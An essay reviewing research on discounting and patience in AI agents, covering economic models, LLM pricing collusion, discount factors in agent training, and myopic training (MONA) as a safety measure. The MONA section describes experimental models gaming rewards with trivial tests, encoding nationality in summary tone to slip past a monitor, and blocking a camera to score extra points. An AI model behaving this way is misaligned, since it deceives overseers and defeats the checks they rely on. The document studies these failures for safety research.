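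Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, worked out how much accuracy makes up for how much impatience. In each period, chance selects one of several states, always with the same true probabilities p_s. Trader i believes that the probabilities are q_s and never revises this belief. Its survival index is

log γ_i − Σ p_s log(p_s/q_s).

The sum, called relative entropy, measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth and is zero when they are correct. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning its consumption falls toward zero.

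A trader with logarithmic utility and discount factor γ consumes a fraction 1−γ of its wealth in each period and bets the rest in proportion to its beliefs. If two traders share the same beliefs but have discount factors of 0.95 and 0.99, the less patient one consumes more, so its wealth shrinks by about 4% per period relative to the other's. Its relative wealth halves in 17 periods, and if the two started equal, it has 1.6% of their combined wealth after 100.

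Now suppose they bet on a fair coin, and only the impatient trader knows that it is fair. The patient trader loses money on its bets. If it thinks the coin lands heads more than 64% of the time, it loses money faster than the impatient trader overspends, so the impatient trader survives and the patient one vanishes.

An impatient AI agent might survive competition with patient rivals if it were much better at forecasting. How much better it has to be depends on how often they bet. Suppose an agent with a half-life of 1.8 days competes against a rival that hardly discounts at all. If they bet on one coin flip a day, the agent survives only if its rival thinks heads comes up more than 87% of the time. If they bet on one flip an hour, the threshold falls to 59%. This is because discounting sets the agent back by the same amount each day, while better information helps it on every bet. Steep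 impatience is therefore easiest to survive in work such as trading, where results arrive quickly, and hardest where a single bet takes years to settle.

The impatient trader's advantage also has to last. Blume and Easley showed in their first paper that markets favour traders who learn by Bayes' rule from a set of possibilities that includes the truth. A patient rival that learns this way stops repeating its mistake, while the impatient trader keeps overspending at the same rate.

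Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, compared learning methods in markets where every trader tries to grow its wealth as fast as possible. They measured regret, the shortfall in growth relative to the best fixed investment rule in hindsight. A trader survives only if its regret stays within a constant of every competitor's. A common type of learning algorithm has regret that grows slowly, with the logarithm of time, but a Bayesian trader with the true model among its candidates still drives the algorithm out of the market. If all of the Bayesian's candidate models are even slightly wrong, its regret grows in proportion to time and it loses to the algorithm.

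The model has no discounting, but its comparison is still relevant to impatient traders. Overspending by 4% per period also causes a loss that grows in proportion to time, so an impatient trader with perfect information should eventually lose to a patient one whose losses from mistakes grow only logarithmically. The impatient trader could outlast a patient one who is permanently wrong, and such traders may be common, since real forecasters rarely have the exact truth among the hypotheses they consider.

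Both of Blume and Easley's results assume a fairly stable world. *The Market Organism* assumes that total resources stay within fixed limits, and its conclusions can fail if resources grow too quickly. This could matter if AI causes very fast economic growth.

### Patience in a simulated price war

In these models, no single trader can influence prices. When there are only a few sellers, those who care about the future can also keep prices high by threatening a price war.

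Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this with language models. Two copies of a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 sold the same product, which cost each $1 to supply. Each seller could see both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, but not the formula for demand. The prompt gave each seller a discount factor of either 0.95 or 0. A run ended once the prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

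If each seller maximised its profit in a single round, both would charge about $1.47, while a monopolist would charge $1.92. Over ten runs, two patient sellers settled at an average price of $1.80, two short-sighted sellers at $1.47, and a mixed pair at $1.62. In one representative run of the mixed pair, the patient seller charged about $1.65 and the short-sighted one about $1.60.

Keppo and colleagues do not report profits, but their demand formula gives them. The short-sighted seller in that run earned about 0.298 per round and the patient one about 0.264, so the short-sighted seller earned 13% more. It undercut a rival that chose to avoid a price war. Even so, a firm would do better to use a patient seller whichever kind its rival used:

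| Profit per round | Against a patient rival | Against a short-sighted rival |
|---|---|---|
| Patient seller | 0.327 | 0.264 |
| Short-sighted seller | 0.298 | 0.223 |

Choosing the short-sighted seller costs a firm about 9% of its profit against a patient rival and about 16% against a short-sighted one. The patient rival loses even more, about 19%, so a firm that watches only its market share might think impatience was helping.

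Ordinary price leadership probably explains much of the mixed result. If the short-sighted seller always chooses the most profitable reply to the other's last price, the patient seller does best by holding its price at about $1.62, and the short-sighted seller charges about $1.54. Both earn more than if both charged $1.47, but the short-sighted seller earns more than the patient one. The prices in the experiment were somewhat higher than these, and a seller that cared only about the current round would have charged about five cents less than the short-sighted seller did.

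A discount factor of 0 is also much more extreme than competition of this kind requires for harm to occur. In the theory that Keppo and colleagues use, a seller that undercuts gains for one round, after which both sellers charge the competitive price forever. Let π_c be the profit from keeping the agreed high price, π_d the profit from undercutting it and π* the competitive profit. The seller keeps the high price if

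γ ≥ (π_d − π_c)/(π_d − π*).

At $1.80, if the seller can undercut by any amount, the right-hand side is about 0.26. An agent with a half-life of 1.8 days meets this condition if a rival answers its price cuts within about three and a half days. In an online market where prices change daily, even steep discounting of the future might lose the firm no money in this respect. If prices change once a week, the agent's γ per round is only about 0.07, so the firm loses the benefit of high prices.

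A check with another model, GPT-5-mini, gave less clear results. Over five runs, two patient sellers charged an average of $2.31, above the monopoly price, and earned about 0.24 each per round. A patient seller and a short-sighted one averaged $2.00. Each would earn about 0.33 at that price, so including a short-sighted seller probably raised profits by reducing the overpricing. Two short-sighted sellers charged about $1.05 and made almost nothing. Even a seller who cared only about the current round would have earned more by charging $1.47, so changing the discount factor in the prompt evidently affected more than the sellers' patience.

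In both versions, the extra profit comes from customers paying more, and no seller can invest in a better product or cheaper production. The experiment therefore omits the kind of work in which impatience should hurt a firm most.

### The owner's patience and the agent's

Ramsey's families and Blume and Easley's traders own the wealth they manage and decide how much of it to consume. An AI agent that works for a firm usually doesn't own the firm's wealth or make that decision. If the agent discounts the future with a half-life of 1.8 days but owns nothing, its discount rate does not determine how much the firm saves. The firm's owners decide how much profit to reinvest and how much to pay out, so Ramsey's mechanism depends on their discount rate, and they can be as patient as the owners of competing firms.

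The agent can still harm the firm by earning a lower return on what the owners invest. With logarithmic utility and no wage income, an owner's wealth grows at about r − ρ, the return minus the owner's discount rate, so a return one percentage point lower has the same effect as a discount rate one point higher. Suppose two firms have equally patient owners, but one earns 7% a year and the other, which uses an impatient agent, earns 6%. The second firm's wealth would halve relative to the first's in about 70 years. If the agent's refusal of slow projects reduced the return to 2%, this would take about 14 years. If the agent owned the capital and consumed it at the rate implied by its own discount rate, it would use up half in less than two days.

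The models apply directly if the agent controls the investment decision, for example if it runs a fund and may spend the gains, or manages a subsidiary and decides how much of the earnings to retain. Fixing the total investment budget wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the agent would still choose which projects to fund. With a half-life of 1.8 days, it would spend a research budget on quick improvements or leave much of it unspent. To benefit from their own patience, the owners have to decide on slow projects themselves or give the agent a reward that already reflects the projects' later value.

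If AI agents own property, Ramsey's mechanism supports the LessWrong commenter's case for making them less patient than humans, because impatient agents would tend to sell their capital to patient humans and live on what they earn. But if another developer built patient agents that could own and reinvest wealth, those agents would grow richer relative to the impatient agents and to any humans less patient than themselves.

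## Experiments on discounting in language-model agents

Economic models assign each actor a discount factor, but a developer who wanted an impatient language model would have to add discounting, because standard training leaves it out. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, reviewed how researchers apply reinforcement learning to language models and found that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor, γ, to 1, which means no discounting. The few researchers who have compared other values mostly wanted better performance. Their experiments give some idea of how much performance an agent loses through discounting, but the researchers didn't measure whether discounting made an agent safer.

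Training doesn't need a discount because every attempt ends, so the rewards always add up to a finite sum. Many training set-ups give a single reward at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With γ below 1, a step k steps before the end gets credit for only γ^k of that reward, so a long correct answer earns less than a short one. Yang and colleagues suggest that a discount could be an easy way to keep outputs short.

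The size of this effect depends on what counts as a step. A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At γ = 0.95 per token, the first token of a 200-token answer would get credit for about 0.004% of the reward. Researchers who have tested discounts on agents therefore counted each turn as a step. A turn is one message or tool call from the model, followed by the result.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular training method, usually cannot apply a discount. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and GRPO strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) point out in *GEM* that GRPO usually treats an agent's whole attempt as a single action. This leaves no later steps to discount, so the discount factor γ is in effect fixed at 1.

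### The AppWorld comparison

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared discount factors at three model sizes. The experiments used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which an agent carries out requests through a series of tool calls. One request is to move the wake-up alarm earlier and turn off the other alarms. The agent completes a task only if the apps' final state passes all of the task's automatic checks.

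Researchers trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters on 90 tasks, then tested them on 168 others. Each attempt could last up to 50 turns. Their method, ProCredit, reruns the task's checks after every turn. If a turn raises the share of checks passed, the model earns half of that increase as a reward. It earns a further 1 at the end if the attempt succeeds.

Training uses these rewards to compare whole attempts at the same task by their total reward, without discounting, and to credit each turn with the rewards that arrive from that turn onward, discounted by γ. Ma and colleagues normally set γ to 1, but they also trained models with γ = 0.95. They compared the same two values for GiGPO, an earlier method that uses 0.95 by default and compares turns that began from the same point in a task.

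The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed, averaged over three training runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Model | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | ProCredit, γ = 1 | GiGPO, γ = 0.95 | GiGPO, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 68.5 ± 2.5 | 71.5 ± 0.5 | 64.5 ± 3.8 | 64.7 ± 5.1 |
| 9B | 68.2 ± 5.7 | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 69.8 ± 2.2 | 75.3 ± 2.0 |
| 35B | 65.1 ± 7.4 | 78.7 ± 0.9 | 57.0 ± 3.3 | 74.4 ± 5.2 |

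The discount lowered ProCredit's completion rate by about 3 percentage points at 4B, 10 at 9B and 13.5 at 35B. Plain GRPO, the older method, completed 66.3%, 72.8% and 75.0% of the tasks at those sizes. A developer who used ProCredit with a discount would therefore have done worse than a rival who used GRPO without one at the two larger sizes, but better at 4B.

The results varied a lot between runs, and each setting had only three. By a rough calculation, none of the three ProCredit gaps would pass a standard significance test on its own, although GiGPO's gaps at 9B and 35B would. The evidence is more convincing taken together, since the gaps at the two larger sizes are all in the same direction. At 35B, ProCredit's results also varied almost nine times as much with the discount as without it, which would have made it harder for a developer to predict the outcome of a training run.

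Larger models did better with γ = 1, but ProCredit gained nothing from the extra size with γ = 0.95. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that the best planning horizon grows as an agent's model of the world improves. But I would not put much weight on the trend, given the spread between runs. The 35B model also activates only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so it isn't simply a larger version of the other two.

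### Why longer attempts lose out

Ma and colleagues call the effect of the discount a "length tax". In their example, two attempts at a task both succeed and pass its three checks. The short attempt passes them on turns 2, 5 and 8, then ends. The long one takes twice as many turns to reach each check, so it ends on turn 16. With γ = 1, the first turn of each attempt gets a credit of 1.5. With γ = 0.95, it gets about 1.11 in the short attempt and 0.79 in the long one.

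Each extra turn reduces the value of all later rewards by 5%, whether the agent wasted the turn or used it to look up something it needed. In training groups where every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit 92% to 94% of the time. When Ma and colleagues recalculated the credit for the same attempts without discounting (γ = 1), the shortest attempt had the highest average only 5% to 16% of the time.

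The models learned to take fewer turns. Ma and colleagues sorted the test tasks by how often models trained with GRPO had solved them, and compared the two discount factors within each group:

| Model and tasks | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| 4B, medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| 4B, hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
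| 9B, easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| 9B, medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| 9B, hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

They conclude that the discount removed steps that medium and hard tasks require. The 9B results support this best, since the discounted model solved only half as many hard tasks. It also lost nearly 7 points on easy tasks, although they describe almost no change there. A weaker model might also give up sooner, so the shorter attempts don't by themselves prove that missing steps caused the failures.

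Still, even an agent that responded perfectly to the discount would skip some useful steps. Suppose it gets a reward only for success and has a 78% chance of success if it finishes now, but could spend one more turn checking its work. At γ = 0.95, the check is worthwhile to the agent only if it raises the chance of success above 82%. A person who wanted the task done correctly would probably do the check for a much smaller improvement.

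Pressure to be brief explains only part of the loss. In another version, Ma and colleagues applied the discount only to groups in which every attempt had succeeded. Completion then fell to 73.6% for the 9B model and 74.3% for the 35B model, a drop between a third and a half as large as the full loss. Completion did not fall for the 4B model.

The rest came from groups that included failures. One likely reason is that discounting shrinks the difference in credit between success and failure for the early turns of a long attempt. In a 34-turn success, the first turn gets credit for only 18% of the final reward. Another problem may be specific to ProCredit, which does not discount its comparison of whole attempts. With γ below 1, the two parts of its training signal reward different things, and a method that applied the discount consistently might lose less.

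### Tasks on which a discount helps or does little harm

Liu and colleagues found that discounting clearly helped a model with 1.7 billion parameters play a simple game. The model had to guess a number between 1 and 50, and after each guess it learned whether the hidden number was higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range with each guess and never needs more than six guesses. Without discounting (γ = 1), a model that counts up from 1 earns as much as one that uses binary search, provided both find the number. Lower discount factors led the model to use fewer turns and moved it toward binary search.

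Penalising length was useful here because the extra guesses achieved nothing. On a difficult AppWorld task, though, some extra turns probably help the agent succeed. A developer can also discourage waste without a discount. Liu and colleagues note that other researchers adjust the maximum number of turns, and Yang and colleagues describe several methods that penalise overlong answers directly. So the gain in efficiency is a fairly weak argument for accepting the losses elsewhere.

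Yao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Definition*, found much smaller losses than Ma and colleagues did, over a much wider range of discount factors. They used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating or cleaning an object, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. These are the success rates:

| γ | Effective horizon | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 turns | 95.6% | 76.3% |
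| 0.90 | 10 turns | 96.1% | 79.2% |
| 0.95 | 20 turns | 96.4% | 78.1% |
| 0.97 | 33 turns | 96.9% | 80.5% |
| 0.99 | 100 turns | 96.9% | 81.0% |

Cutting the effective horizon from 100 turns to 5 lowered performance by only 1.3 points on ALFWorld and 4.7 on WebShop. Yao and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs in this comparison. In their main results, the standard deviation was about half a point on ALFWorld and up to one point on WebShop, so the WebShop drop is probably real and the ALFWorld drop may be too. They didn't test γ = 1, because their method's calculations are guaranteed to converge only when γ is below 1.

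The training method may explain why the losses were so small. It combines all attempts at a task into one map of the situations the agent reached, then works backward from the final results to estimate the value of each situation, multiplying by γ at every step. It compares each action with the others taken from the same situation and puts the differences on a common scale. An early action therefore still gets a strong training signal, even if the discount has shrunk the reward to a fraction of its size. If this is right, a developer could avoid some of the loss in the AppWorld experiment by changing how training assigns credit. The tasks may matter too, since a score of 96% on ALFWorld leaves little room for improvement.

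### From turns to calendar time

These experiments used tasks that last dozens of turns at most, while the commercial worry is about work that pays off after months or years. The two are easier to compare in half-lives. At γ = 0.95, the half-life is about 13.5 turns, so a hard AppWorld task lasts roughly 2.5 half-lives. A job that pays off after four or five days would be equivalent for an agent with a half-life of 1.8 days.

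An agent with that half-life would probably do AppWorld tasks as well as any other agent. If an attempt takes ten minutes, the discount reduces the final reward by only about 0.3%. But a three-month project spans 50 half-lives, far outside the range that any of these researchers tested. The AppWorld losses suggest that problems could begin with work lasting only a few half-lives, but they don't show how performance would fall over months. The break-even calculation is still a better guide to that, and it implies that the agent would usually refuse the project.

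The length tax also depends on the number of turns, not the time taken, so a model could avoid some of it by combining several tool calls into one longer message, even if it finished no sooner.

A discount in training also doesn't necessarily make the finished model impatient. The shorter attempts could come from a habit of finishing early that the model learned in AppWorld, rather than from a general preference for early rewards. Such a model might still plan carefully for next year if asked. Ma and colleagues did not offer their models a choice between a small reward soon and a larger one later, which would have been one way to test for such a preference.

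### How patient existing models seem to be

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, asked 16 ordinary models to choose on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, a year or five years. They varied the larger sum in small steps, asked each question 20 times, and worked out which annual interest rate best matched each model's answers.

The annual discount rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini (a half-life of about 18 years) to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (about 6 years). Most of the models were fairly consistent. In a separate check on six of them, giving the user any of 36 names made almost no difference. Among the newer models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest rate, at 11.3%. It was especially impatient over one month, and Fish and colleagues suggest this would make sense if the model was allowing for the trouble of arranging a later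 payment.

These rates are similar to ordinary interest rates on savings and loans, and the models may just have been giving sensible financial advice. The rate that matches a half-life of 1.8 days is more than a thousand times the highest rate here, so developers who wanted that much impatience would have to move a model very far from its usual answers. Fish and colleagues considered only rates up to 20%, so their test could not have measured a rate that high.

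Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave language models a questionnaire that psychologists give to people. It is based on the assumption that the value of a reward falls with delay as 1/(1 + kD), where D is the delay in days and a higher k means less patience. People had a k of about 0.013, so a reward lost half its value to them when delayed by about 77 days. The models had k values below 0.005, three to eight times lower than the human figure, so the delay needed to halve a reward's value was at least 200 days.

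By this measure too, the models are more patient than people. But 200 days is much shorter than the 6 to 18 years in EconEvals. The two studies used different models and assumed different discount curves, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. I also suspect neither number measures a fixed trait. Even within the second study, small changes in method had large effects. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a model with 4 billion parameters less patient and one with 8 billion more patient.

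Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models could take a deadline into account. They offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. When the prompt gave a deadline between one and five years away, only the six-month option could pay out in time. Their main model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, chose the ten-year option about half the time. Its answers depended mostly on the order of the options, and the size of the reward had almost no effect.

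In the same test on 29 other models, only leading commercial models, including the Claude family, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the option that met the deadline at least 95% of the time. Some of the smaller Claude models seemed to do so with a crude rule that failed when the deadline was further away. So unreliable reasoning about time is largely a problem of weaker models, though stronger ones sometimes have it too.

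These results don't show how a model behaves on a long task. A model might use a 5% interest rate to choose investments for a user and still abandon a difficult programming job early, because its training rewarded short attempts. Fish and colleagues leave open whether the rates they measured apply in other contexts. Researchers could test this by asking the same money questions of the models that Ma and colleagues trained with and without a discount. If both groups gave the same answers, questionnaires would be a poor way to check whether a developer had made an agent impatient.

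### Changing a model's patience after training

The easiest way to change a model's apparent patience is to instruct it. Fish and colleagues told models that the user wanted choices consistent with a particular annual interest rate, between 1% and 20%. The 15 models they tested this way chose correctly 94% to 100% of the time. A firm could probably use the same method to make a capable model discount explicit financial choices more steeply, although they did not test rates anywhere near those proposed for safety.

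Vaguer instructions worked less well in an earlier study. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models choices between small sums, such as 20 cents in one week or in four. They told each model to be either "future-oriented" or "present-oriented" and compared the discount factors implied by its answers. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to a difference of 0.33, the largest the test could register. GPT-4o could become less patient when told to think about the future.

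GPT-4o was also tested in EconEvals, where it followed the stated interest rate 98% of the time. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Fish and colleagues gave a number and asked the model to explain its reasoning. Mazyaki and colleagues used a general phrase and required a single-digit reply, which would favour models that reason privately before they answer. The two models that responded well both reason this way. They also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine a national disaster. That sensitivity is useful in an assistant but would weaken a safety measure, because changing the role in the prompt might partly undo the measure.

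Rios-Sialer and colleagues tried to change the patience of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by altering its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. They found a direction in these activations that separates short-term from long-term answers. They then added a multiple of that direction to the activations as the model ran, a technique called steering.

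At the best setting found, steering multiplied the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by about 3.4. Judging from the average scores, that is roughly equivalent to raising the share of long-term answers from 54% to 80%. Steering worked in both directions. When the model wrote freely, it wrote about urgent problems if steered toward the short term and about strategy if steered toward the long term.

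The researchers could read the model's preference most easily at layer 26, where they told short-term from long-term answers with 99% accuracy, but steering had little effect there and worked best at layers 19 to 22. A developer who can detect impatience at one layer therefore can't assume that adjusting that layer will change it. The model's writing also got worse when the researchers made the steering a fifth stronger, so they had little room to increase it.

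Developers can apply steering without retraining the model, which makes it attractive for safety but also easy to weaken without telling anyone. The effect in this experiment was much too small to work as a deliberate discount. If steering toward the short term changed the odds by the same factor of 3.4, a model that would otherwise choose a drastic plan half the time would still choose it 23% of the time.

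## Getting long projects out of short-sighted agents

A firm can get slow work out of an impatient agent by estimating what each step will be worth in the long run and rewarding the agent for it right away. The agent then doesn't have to wait for the distant payoff. Employers do much the same when they pay salaries to engineers whose product won't sell for years. As long as its estimates are good, the firm loses little by deliberately making its agent discount the future.

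### Why a correct estimate can replace patience

Suppose the firm's own discount factor is γ. In each situation s, it wants the agent to take the action a with the highest

r(s, a) + γV(s′).

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and V(s′) is what the firm can expect to gain from then on by always acting well. A patient agent has to work out the second term itself. But an overseer can estimate that term and add it to the immediate reward, so the agent receives the whole sum for the step. An agent that looks only one step ahead then makes the same choice as a patient one. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proves this for an overseer whose estimates are perfect.

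They also prove a result for a more modest overseer, who rates each situation by how well a human expert would do from there. The one-step agent does at least as well as the expert, because at every step it can take either the expert's action or one the overseer rates higher. An agent that only imitated the expert would never do better than the expert.

Errors in the overseer's estimates can lead the agent to choose worse actions. If each estimate can be off by as much as ε, the overseer may overrate a poor action by ε and underrate the best one by ε, so the agent may pick an action that is 2ε worse. If this happens at every step, the firm can lose up to 2ε/(1−γ) in total reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the largest possible total is 100. To keep the loss below 10 in the worst case, the overseer would have to get every estimate within 0.05 of the true value. Ordinary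 errors usually do less harm. For example, if the overseer overrates every option equally, the agent's choice doesn't change. A consistent bias toward one kind of work is more serious because it repeatedly distorts the agent's choices.

The reward also has to arrive quickly. Milestones months apart would hardly motivate an agent with a half-life of 1.8 days. If the firm pays at the end of each day, the agent still gives that payment about 68% of its full weight in the morning. To pay an impatient agent by milestone, the firm therefore has to put a value on each day's progress.

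### A ten-year drug programme

This table gives illustrative figures for a company with a discount rate of 5% a year, developing a drug that would be worth $2 billion on approval in year 10. The company pays for each stage when the stage begins, and the last column gives the programme's value at that point, after subtracting the costs still to come.

| Stage | Years | Cost | Chance of success | Value at start of stage |
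|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | 0–3 | $20m | 40% | $15m |
| Safety trial in people | 3–5 | $30m | 60% | $103m |
| First trial in patients | 5–7 | $60m | 40% | $244m |
| Large trial and approval | 7–10 | $200m | 60% | $837m |

The company calculates these values by working backwards from the final payoff. At the start of the large trial, a 60% chance of $2 billion three years later is worth $1,037 million, and subtracting the cost of the trial leaves $837 million. At the beginning of the programme, the whole project is worth only $15 million, but that is enough to justify starting it.

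An agent with a half-life of 1.8 days would ignore even a $103 million prize for completing the laboratory stage in three years. The overseer can instead pay the agent whenever the estimated value of the programme rises. Suppose an early experiment would raise the chance of passing the first stage from 40% to 41%. That increase is worth 1% of $103 million, discounted for three years, or about $0.9 million. If the experiment costs $0.2 million and takes a day, both the agent and the company gain from running it.

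But the $0.9 million depends on a guess about the large trial's chance of success, and that trial ends in year 10. If the chance is 45% rather than 60%, the programme loses about $2 million on average and the company should not start it. An agent paid according to the mistaken estimate would start it anyway and earn its full reward for years. Even the trial's result would be only weak evidence about which figure was right, because it is a single success or failure.

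The earlier milestones reveal little about this. Animal studies and the safety trial mostly show whether people can tolerate the drug. The first trial in patients may show a short-term effect, but only the large trial shows whether patients do better, and a rare side effect may not appear until after approval. Railways have a similar problem. Engineers can measure every kilometre of track, but nobody knows how many passengers will come until the trains run, and a line that is two-thirds built may carry none. The most important choices, such as which disease to treat or which route to build, are also made first, when estimates are least reliable.

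A patient agent would face this uncertainty too, so the firm falls behind a rival only to the extent that the rival's agent can estimate the future better than the firm's overseer can.

### MONA

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a training method that applies this idea. Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would reject if they understood it. Under MONA, training strengthens an action only for the reward it earns at that step, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. That reward includes approval feedback, in which an overseer judges how useful the step is for what comes later, without seeing what it led to. An agent earns nothing for preparing a trick whose benefit the overseer can't see, so it has no incentive to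 learn the trick.

This is much stricter than a half-life of 1.8 days, which would leave a fast agent plenty of time to manipulate tomorrow's approval.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended mainly on the share of tests it passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to repeat one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The model earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward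 but wrote better programs.

In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to decide whether to lend. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.4. Ordinary training raised the score above 0.4, although a monitor almost never found a mention of nationality in the summaries. The model had learned to describe similar finances more gloomily for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers switched the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and switching the nationalities did not change its score.

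The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where the agent's job is to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The agent gets a point for every box, so it can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. The agent learned to do this under ordinary training. With MONA and accurate approval, it pushed in only one box. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the job reliably, but it still did well over a range of horizons without blocking the camera. A firm with a poor overseer would therefore have a reason to lengthen its agent's horizon, and might lengthen it too far.

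MONA reduced the measured reward in all three settings, but a firm would be glad to lose most of that reward because the agents had earned it by cheating. A firm should worry instead about losing honest strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought it was a blunder at the time but later recognised it as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it.

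None of the three settings rewards an honest strategy of this kind, so the experiments don't measure how much MONA would cost a firm. The two language-model tasks have only two steps each, far fewer than a long project. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on current systems because they think the dangers are still limited. They also warn that MONA doesn't stop an agent from deceiving its overseer within a single step, and doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will never plan a deception over several steps.

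### The price of a good overseer

In the main Camera Dropbox experiment, the overseer's approval came from a nearly ideal source, a policy that already did the job properly. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced that source with an overseer that learned from examples. This overseer used two simple statistical models to predict how likely an action was to end in the intended behaviour and how likely it was to end in cheating. The agent's reward was the first probability minus the second.

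| Training | Cheated | Did the job as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with the learned overseer never cheated, but it did its job only 11.9% of the time. An agent that can barely push a box into a hole has little opportunity to cheat, so this result is weak evidence of safety. It is also weak evidence that the agent couldn't learn the job, because Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, about 30 full-length games. The figures for the other two rows come from the original researchers' runs of about a million steps. Heath also ran most settings only once. With more training, the agent might have learned to do the job or to cheat.

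Heath's overseer also needs examples of cheating that someone has already identified to learn what cheating looks like, but one of MONA's attractions is that the overseer doesn't have to recognise cheating.

For language-model agents, good estimates of each step's value take a lot of labour or computing power. *TRCA* (2026), a paper on scoring the steps of long tasks, describes two common approaches, which are to have people label steps on a large scale or to run many trial continuations and see how well they turn out. Training on the final result alone takes fewer resources, but *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a single reward at the end doesn't show which actions contributed to it. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), researchers had tested methods for crediting individual steps on tasks of 5 to 30 turns, whereas programming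 agents often take 50 to 100 or more. At that length, estimating the value of each turn becomes resource-intensive and unreliable. The survey also calls the problem largely unsolved when the reward itself comes from an uncertain judgement, as it does with approval feedback.

Learning from outcomes also makes the automatic approach less safe. Farquhar and colleagues tried something similar in the loan setting. They had a frozen copy of the model make the lending decision from each summary, then used the result as the approval for that summary. The agent again learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone, and the frozen copy responded to it. They think that making approval depend more on outcomes will generally earn the agent more reward but make it less safe. If the overseer waits for the final result and passes it back to every step, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

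This lets a developer weaken the safety measure while leaving the agent's horizon at one step, by basing approval on more information about outcomes. The agent will probably perform better, and anyone who checks only the horizon will miss the change.

In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that myopic training "comes with a performance cost" and that a naive version might produce agents incapable of long-term planning. They propose approval feedback as a remedy, since people can often recognise a good step that they would not have thought of themselves. For example, a programmer may see at once that a test covers an important case. Shah and colleagues leave open whether such methods can be made competitive. Their assessment is cautious even though several of them also worked on MONA and so have some reason to favour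 the method.

### What a rival could gain by looking further ahead

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that a firm would lose little by using only AI with short-term goals. They imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. The second firm would dominate only if AI with long-term goals were much more useful than people assisted by short-term AI, which they doubt.

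Barak and Edelman's main reason is that the distant future is hard for anyone to predict. A sophisticated weather model beats a simple one over the next few days, but its advantage disappears over longer periods. They expect the same in business, where the outcome depends on many unpredictable people. An AI adviser can explain how a decision would raise revenue or market share, and a person can judge the explanation. An AI chief executive would be worth more than an adviser only if it could find elaborate strategies that nobody else could evaluate, and Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work outside games like chess.

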